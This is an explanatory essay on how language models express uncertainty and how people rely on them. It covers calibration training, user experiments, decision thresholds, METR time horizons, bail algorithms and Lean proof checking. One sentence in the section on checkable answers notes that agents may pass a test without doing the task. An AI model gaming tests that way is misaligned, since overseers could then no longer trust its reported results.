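Training after pretraining may strengthen a model's habit of sounding confident, and some earlier studies found that it does. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that *instruction tuning*, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, did not generally harm calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066. But that study calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, not from a number that the model stated. Instruction tuning could leave those probabilities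 well calibrated and still teach a model to write "95%" too often.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to end its response with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward was 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This equals one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore highest when c matches the model's true chance of being right, and it increases as that chance improves.

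After training, the model's accuracy hardly changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%, but its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues also taught a model to insert a marker into its reasoning when a step seemed doubtful. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If p is the chance of being right, using the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), which is when p is below about 57%. The trained model, combined with a small detector that read its internal state near the marker, picked out 88% of wrong answers for a further search of documents, compared with 15% for the untrained model with the same kind of detector.

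Training of this kind doesn't always help a model tell right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for stating accurate confidence, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at telling them apart. The model still chose among a few high confidence values. It had almost never stated a low one, so it seldom received a reward for doing so and had little chance to learn when low confidence was correct. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its success rate dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%.

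Wang and colleagues dealt with this by first showing the model examples of responses with a wide range of confidence levels. Training with each of the five reward methods they tried then improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers.

### Confidence in a steady mistake

Even successful training may teach a model something narrower than knowing when it is wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to predict the probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question before answering it. On topics held back from training, the correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models had stated before training.

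They then compared these predictions with a second quantity, the *consistency* of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 97% to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is about 0.88.

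On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the models' predictions of their own accuracy closely followed their actual accuracy. On unfamiliar topics in science and medicine, the predictions followed the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. One model's predictions on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the result of picking at random.

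Yax and colleagues explain that a model has no direct access to the truth. If its training text contained a common error, the model may be as confident in that error as in a true claim, and there may be no internal difference between the two. Consistency is then its best general signal of whether a claim is true. Training on a particular kind of question can also teach it how well it usually does on such questions, but this doesn't carry over to other subjects.

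The models answered without reasoning step by step, and larger models that do reason may be better at catching their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' check, asking the same question again, would expose DeepSeek's guess at Kalai's birthday because the date changes, but it doesn't expose a mistake that the model repeats. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, one model made nine errors and the other made eight. All three additional answers supported the original mistake in four of the first model's errors and two of the second's.

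### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has looked for both kinds of error in chatbots the public uses. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes ten weeks of putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Staff graded the answers to 22 questions by hand, checking whether the facts were right and up to date, whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and gave good sources, whether its answer stayed materially the same, and whether it treated civic questions fairly.

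Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive subjects, including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed policy changes. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. In a handful of cases, answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

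The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but the chatbots attempted every question and rarely indicated when they lacked the information. The models included Claude-4.5-Haiku, Gemini-3-Flash and ChatGPT-4o. Giving them examples to follow made their answers shorter but less accurate.

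Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, and newer models may do better on them. Asking the same questions every day is still useful, because someone who asks once can't see that the answer would have been different the day before. Repetition helps less when a rule has changed since the model was trained, because a chatbot that gives the old rule every day will look consistent. Full Fact's staff had to compare the answer with the current rule to catch that mistake.

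## How people respond to stated and missing uncertainty

Unlike Full Fact's staff, most people who ask a chatbot a question have only its answer to rely on. Recent experiments suggest that once a chatbot has offered an answer, people seldom admit that they don't know.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about films over five experiments. The questions concerned small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which language models tend to get wrong because texts seldom mention them. Everyone could decline to answer. Some people could also see answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong.

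In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with it. In a repeat that used only stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

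| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with the model gave about a third as many right answers as people without it. If they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have had at least as many right answers, so some must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Only the third experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 30 without the model and 76 with it. With money at stake, the averages were 38 without the model and 74 with it.

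Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, which reminded them of the payments before every question, they consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. But people with the model still answered far too often. They answered 92% of the questions, got about 17% of those right, and lost an average of 36 cents. People without it lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

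The participants could not easily have known that the model was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues are too quick to argue from its errors that following it can't be sensible delegation. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them, so somebody used to those models had some reason to follow this one. Nobody has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct. The sums of money in the study were also very small.

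### What people infer from an answer

People may follow wrong answers because they can't tell which answers are wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. They used three models, now old, and recorded the probability each model gave to its own answer, but didn't show participants these probabilities.

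The models assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates ranked the two correctly only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that their explanations didn't convey.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Some of this may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the two models tested on them were right only 50% and 55% of the time. Participants whose everyday questions are easier would have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

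Other participants saw explanations of three lengths, each saying that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their confidence closely matched the stated certainty. It also rose with length, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time after a long explanation and 57% of the time after a statement of only the answer and how sure the model was.

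Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's probability. In that subset, people were better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulates a system whose wording always matches its confidence, but nobody in the study used one. The matching did not improve participants' own answers, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

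Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer who treats "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as equivalent could therefore mislead users unintentionally. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase.

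*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

### When a system admits doubt

Wortman Vaughan urged designers in 2016 to stop concealing uncertainty, and later helped test what happens when a system reveals it. In that study, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which either expressed no uncertainty or hedged some answers, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

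People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw plain answers. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random among right and wrong answers, so the hedges did not help people identify errors. Random hedges improve accuracy only if people do better without the system. Suppose the hedges lead people to discard one in five of the system's answers and look those questions up themselves, getting 60% right. Their overall accuracy rises from 50% to 52% if the system is right half the time, but falls from 90% to 84% if it is right 90% of the time.

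Warnings based on the model's own confidence can help people make better choices. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested a search tool that highlighted parts of its answers according to the model's confidence. On a hard task where the model tended to err, 26% of people made the right choice without highlighting, 53% with low-confidence text highlighted, and 58% with both high- and low-confidence text highlighted. On two routine tasks, accuracy was high with or without highlighting. A useful warning should produce this pattern, though the large gain comes from only one task.

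Warnings can also lead people to reject correct advice. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw an AI's confidence followed fewer of its wrong suggestions but rejected more of its right ones. The level of detail may also affect how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of breaking down the uncertainty in a model's answer. People who saw the uncertainty for each word agreed with the model more and were surer of their own final answers than people who saw it for each relation the answer described. Yet the groups reported about the same confidence in the model's answers.

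### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Trusting a system is different from relying on it, which helps explain that last result. Neither shows whether people make better decisions. An experiment that measured trust, reliance and decision quality found that the three diverged.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

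| Average displayed confidence | Trust in the AI's overall ability | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 4.9 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 5.2 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 5.2 | 70% | 7.2 points |

People's reported trust did not differ significantly between the overconfident, underconfident and calibrated systems. They took the overconfident system's advice most often but gained most from the calibrated one. The overconfident system led them to accept more wrong suggestions, and the underconfident system led them to reject more right ones. Just over a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated system recognized whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

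In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low and gave them feedback on every practice answer. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident system accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They seem to have taken the faulty confidence display as a sign that the AI's answers were worse too, although its accuracy had not changed.

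Developers have good reason to correct a model's confidence before showing it. If a hospital only tells nurses that the scores run high, each nurse has to guess by how much. Replacing an inflated score with the observed rate removes that guesswork.

Learning how answers turn out may correct some of the damage. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of AI advice more than stated confidence did. But many users never find out whether an answer was right.

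A system's stated certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI expressed high rather than low certainty. Whether the AI's advice was correct made about half as much difference, and both effects were small.

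### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Institutions often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this using statistics unrelated to AI, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one experiment, participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

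Across the four online experiments combined, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only "3.9%", but trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it just as much.

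The range also told readers how far off the figure might be, so the comparison isn't purely between numbers and words. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce readers' trust, but it didn't make the figure seem uncertain to them either. Doubling the width of a range did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. This insensitivity is a problem for clinical predictions, where a range from 8% to 58% should worry a patient much more than one from 22% to 26%.

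Later findings are more mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Such a forecast is more like a predictive algorithm's output than an unemployment figure is. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

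Some loss of trust may be deserved. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who thought a number was exact has good reason to trust it less on learning that it isn't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people became less confident in the search engine and answered more accurately. An institution that wants good decisions should therefore worry less about losing trust than about people starting to ignore advice that would have helped them.

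### Experts at work

Many of these experiments recruited members of the public for short online tasks on subjects they knew little about. A doctor, by contrast, knows her subject, sees similar cases for years and is accountable for her mistakes. Her knowledge should help her replace a doubtful suggestion with a better one, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not do.

A person's knowledge may overlap with the AI's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not necessarily improve the work of expert radiologists, and models mathematically how such results could arise. If a radiologist and an AI rely on the same shadow in a scan, treating their judgments as independent counts that shadow twice. In the model, a person who allows for this overlap perfectly never does worse with the AI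 than alone, but a person who overlooks it can, and a more capable AI can even make the pair less accurate.

Training in a subject does not fully protect people from misleading AI explanations. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Experienced doctors might catch more of the errors than these novices did.

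Responsibility for other people doesn't affect everyone the same way either. In interviews for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), three participants distrusted a tool for planning nurses' shifts because a mistake could harm patients, but another was not sceptical at all. One participant felt more confident by the third use, which is good only if the tool's advice is reliable, and that can't be determined from the interviews.

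Professionals' confidence in their work is a poor substitute for checking it. In a small study of people working with AI, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were already more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more valid or complete. One sceptical designer with little expertise in the task produced a notebook that was 63% complete and gave the lowest possible rating to both the result and their own understanding of it.

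To find out whether reported uncertainty helps experts, researchers would need to track experts' decisions and the outcomes, with and without the uncertainty shown, for long enough that habits form. There are many records of real chatbot conversations, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users type next and not most of what users believe or later decide.

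## When an uncertain prediction is good enough to act on

To say that people rely on a system too much, we need some idea of how much they should rely on it. We can calculate this if we know how bad each possible outcome of a decision would be.

### Comparing the risk with the cost

Suppose the hospital can offer extra care to patients who are going home. The care costs 1 unit per patient and always prevents a readmission, which would cost 10. If a patient's chance of returning is p, leaving her untreated costs 10p on average, and treating her costs 1. Treatment is therefore cheaper when 10p is greater than 1. More generally, if acting costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays to act when

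p > C/L

Here the threshold is 10%. The hospital should treat a patient with a 20% risk, even though she would probably not have returned. The table shows what different policies cost for the thousand patients.

| Policy | Treated | Cost of treatment | Cost of readmissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Treat patients labelled "yes" | 100 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
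| Use the overconfident scores | 100 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Use the correct scores | 400 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Correct scores, with "lives alone" recorded | 200 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The labels are right for 87% of patients, but using them saves nothing compared with treating everyone. The 900 patients labelled "no" have an average risk of exactly 10%, so the total is the same whether the hospital treats all of them or none.

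The overconfident model gives the three groups risks of 1%, 5% and 95% instead of 5%, 20% and 60%. The errors for the first and third groups are harmless because the wrong scores fall on the same side of the 10% threshold as the right ones. The error for the second group puts 300 patients with a 20% risk below the threshold. Leaving each of them untreated costs 2 on average, while treating them costs 1, which accounts for the whole difference of 300. The hospital can use inexact scores, but it needs to know which errors would change its decisions.

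A hospital that knew exactly who would return would spend only 150. The correct scores fall far short of that knowledge, but they are still well worth using.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues also base their measure of uncertainty on choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. They stress that this action is best only according to the decision-maker's own beliefs and preferences, and that it can be hard to say what the losses are. They also mention *minimax*, an alternative that uses no probabilities and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst loss for one patient is 1 with treatment and 10 without, so a hospital following minimax would treat everyone. That is reasonable if the hospital has no faith in the scores, but here it leads to a loss 300 higher than using them.

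Real treatments don't always work. If the extra care prevented only half of readmissions, it would save 5p on average instead of 10p, so the threshold would rise to 20%.

The score must also be the patient's risk *without* treatment. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, but the hospital had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that treated them as low-risk would have withdrawn the care that was keeping their death rate down. The same could happen with readmissions once the extra care starts to work, because the next model will learn from patients who received it.

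### Passing on the doubtful cases

A hospital can also use *selective prediction*, in which a model handles the cases it is most confident about and abstains on the rest, leaving them to a doctor. The share of cases the model handles is its *coverage*. If the original readmission model assigns yes/no labels with a 50% cut-off, its confidence in those labels is 95%, 80% and 60% for the three groups, and the hospital can choose the lowest confidence it will accept.

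| Patients the model labels | Coverage | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 5% | 60% | 30 | 5% |
| Scored 5% or 20% | 90% | 90 | 10% |
| All | 100% | 130 | 13% |

Lower coverage reduces the error rate only if the model's confidence ranks the cases well. Suppose a second model differs only in giving the highest-risk group a predicted risk of 99.9% instead of 60%. Its labels haven't changed, so 87% are still correct, but its confidence is now highest for the patients it labels least accurately. If a hospital tried to reduce errors by keeping only the tenth of labels with the highest confidence, 40% of those labels would be wrong, about three times the error rate at full coverage.

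Recalibration would repair that model, but it couldn't separate the 300 patients who share a 20% score into higher and lower risk. If the records showed which patients live alone, the model could identify 200 of those 300 as having a 5% risk. It could then label 800 patients, instead of 600, at an error rate of 5%.

Rabanser measures how far a model falls short of an ideal ranking, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. With that ranking, the readmission model could label 870 patients without a mistake. Rabanser traces the shortfall to five sources of error and shows which remedies can reduce each. Some of the shortfall in this case is irreducible error, which will remain unless the hospital records more about its patients. Rabanser also offers a way to decide when to abstain that takes less computation than training several networks. Developers save copies of one network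 at intervals during its training and treat a case as doubtful if the copies' predictions disagree.

If the model labels only the 600 patients it is surest of, a doctor still has to label the other 400, and the model would have mislabelled 100 of those. Using both therefore produces fewer errors than using the model alone only if the doctor is wrong less than 25% of the time on these hardest cases.

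A decision can also be easy when the label is uncertain. Patients with a 60% risk get the least certain label, "yes", but the hospital has the most reason to treat them, because each treatment saves 5 on average. A doctor's time is better spent on patients whose risk is close to 10%, where a little more information could change the decision.

### How much testing a reliability claim needs

For some uses, an error rate of 5% is far too high, and a developer may promise less than 1%. Suppose a tester runs the system 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of such a record would be

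(1 − f)^300

If f is 1%, this probability is 4.9%, so a system that fails at least 1% of the time would seldom complete this many trials without a failure. Statisticians say the test supports a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't support a much lower rate. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million.

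Good systems can easily fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the system always does the same thing when a task is repeated. The 300 runs then count as only 30 independent trials, which support a failure rate below about 10%. Like any test result, this one applies only to tasks like those in the test.

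### Errors that add up

A low failure rate per step may still be too high for a job with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. To have a 99% chance, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 30,000 trials of a single step without an error.

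The share of error-free runs also depends on whether errors are independent. It could be as high as 99% if all the errors fell in the same few runs, or as low as zero if no run had more than one. The per-step rate alone is consistent with anything between these extremes.

An agent can also notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine errors in ten before moving on, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the agent detects errors in time, which is one reason to measure it directly instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

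### What a 50% time horizon means

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well they perform on long tasks by their *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. A task's length is the typical time taken by the skilled professionals who succeed at it. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

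The 27 hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long such a model can work alone. The even chance is also an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belongs to is therefore much more informative than knowing the average, and trying again is pointless for the third that it always failed.

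A 50% horizon is a poor guide to how an agent will do on tasks that must nearly always succeed. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, an agent has about a 71% chance of success on a task half as long as its 50% horizon, and one with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The GPT-5 results show that real performance is less regular, because tasks of similar length differ so much. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

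The horizons are approximate. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon might then really be about 4 hours or 23 hours. Horizons doubled at nearly the same rate in every version of the analysis.

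Equal ratios between AI time horizons don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

For a manager deciding what to delegate, the kind of task matters more than these corrections. METR's standard tasks are self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

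Figures from everyday work are lower and vary widely. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

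*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For matched models, the estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may be artificial, because Naam derived the benchmark estimates from scores on a different index and staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason for an organisation to keep a record of its own tasks and rely on that.

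### Compared with whom?

Whether an agent that fails half the time is a good choice may depend on how often a colleague would fail at the same task. However, people's error rates are often unknown and can be difficult to measure.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg's team trained a model to predict that risk from defendants' records. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

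Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges see things that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and may have jailed the most dangerous ones. Kleinberg's team partly got around this by comparing judges who were assigned similar cases, some of whom were much more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and used the model to select which of them to jail as well, until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. The model's additional selections prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' did. In a broader simulation, the model reduced missed dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates.

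Critics have questioned on several grounds whether this result would lead to better court decisions. Judges may have aims that the model ignores, such as keeping a parent at home, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be deliberate. Kleinberg's team checked several such aims and still found gains. Ashesh Rambachan later worked out the assumptions needed to distinguish mistaken predictions from different aims, and estimated that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes about risk. His estimate supports the original finding but doesn't show that judges in general predict badly.

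John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued in 2018 that risk tools for bail can make "zombie predictions", which are based on conditions that no longer exist. If a city starts texting defendants reminders of their court dates, more of them will turn up, and a model trained on older records will overstate their risk of missing court.

The simulation also assumes that the model's prediction determines the decision, whereas in court a judge usually sees the prediction and then decides. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. Megan Stevenson found that this changed their decisions only slightly, and that the changes faded as the judges went back to their old habits. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. A court that wants to know whether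 a score helps should therefore compare the decisions of judges who have it with those of judges who don't.

I don't think these criticisms excuse human judgment from the same test. But even if a model predicts missed court dates better than a judge, someone still has to decide how high the risk must be to justify jail. Under the cost-ratio rule, that depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned to court, which can't be determined from records of past court dates.

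### Answers that can be checked

A judge can't check a prediction about a defendant before acting on it, but when an output can be checked, a much less reliable source may be good enough. Suppose a task would take an engineer 27 hours, an agent has a 50% chance of completing it, and the engineer needs two hours to check the result. If she tries the agent first, checks its work, and does the task herself when it fails, she will spend 15.5 hours on average. Without the check, she would hand over faulty work half the time. By the cost-ratio rule, trying the agent and checking its result is worthwhile whenever the agent's chance of success is above 2/27, or about 7%.

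A test used to check a model's answers has to be reliable, especially if most of the answers are wrong. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers are right, and a test accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is barely more likely to be right than wrong. Agents may also find ways to pass a test without doing the task, which is why METR's staff look through suspicious runs by hand.

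Mathematical proofs can be checked about as strictly as anything can. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. A model that found a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and the kernel would reject the failures. When OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

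On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^2.25. Many researchers had expected n². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes what the Lean proof assistant checks. A short, readable file defines the permitted programs, counts each addition, subtraction and multiplication as one step, and states that the exponent is 9/4. Readers who want to rely on the result can study that file instead of the 111-page paper.

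Someone still has to run the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof, more than 250,000 lines long, without OpenAI's build programs. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof. A bug in one kernel could let a false proof through, but the same bug is unlikely to be in both. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no steps marked as unfinished.

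The kernel confirms the formal statement, which may differ from how a reader understands the result. The paper's main theorem allows programs to divide, while the formal version doesn't. This matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division leaves it unchanged over infinite fields, which include the ordinary numbers. The paper also states that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, but Lean has not checked that bound.

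A formal statement can be true for an uninteresting reason. For example, "Every circuit that does this job is large" is true if no circuit does the job. The paper implies a result of this form about circuits that test a list for repeated entries, but OpenAI had formalized it only for a special kind of network. Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that the result also holds for ordinary circuits, and then constructed a circuit that does the job, which shows that the result isn't true merely because no such circuit exists.

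The kernel also doesn't test whether a theorem is useful. The new exponent describes how the amount of computation grows for very large tables and, as Maier notes, won't change practical computing. To understand the result, people still need explanations such as Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), which covers the faster method that OpenAI published in October. Several mathematicians have also reproved that part in their own ways.

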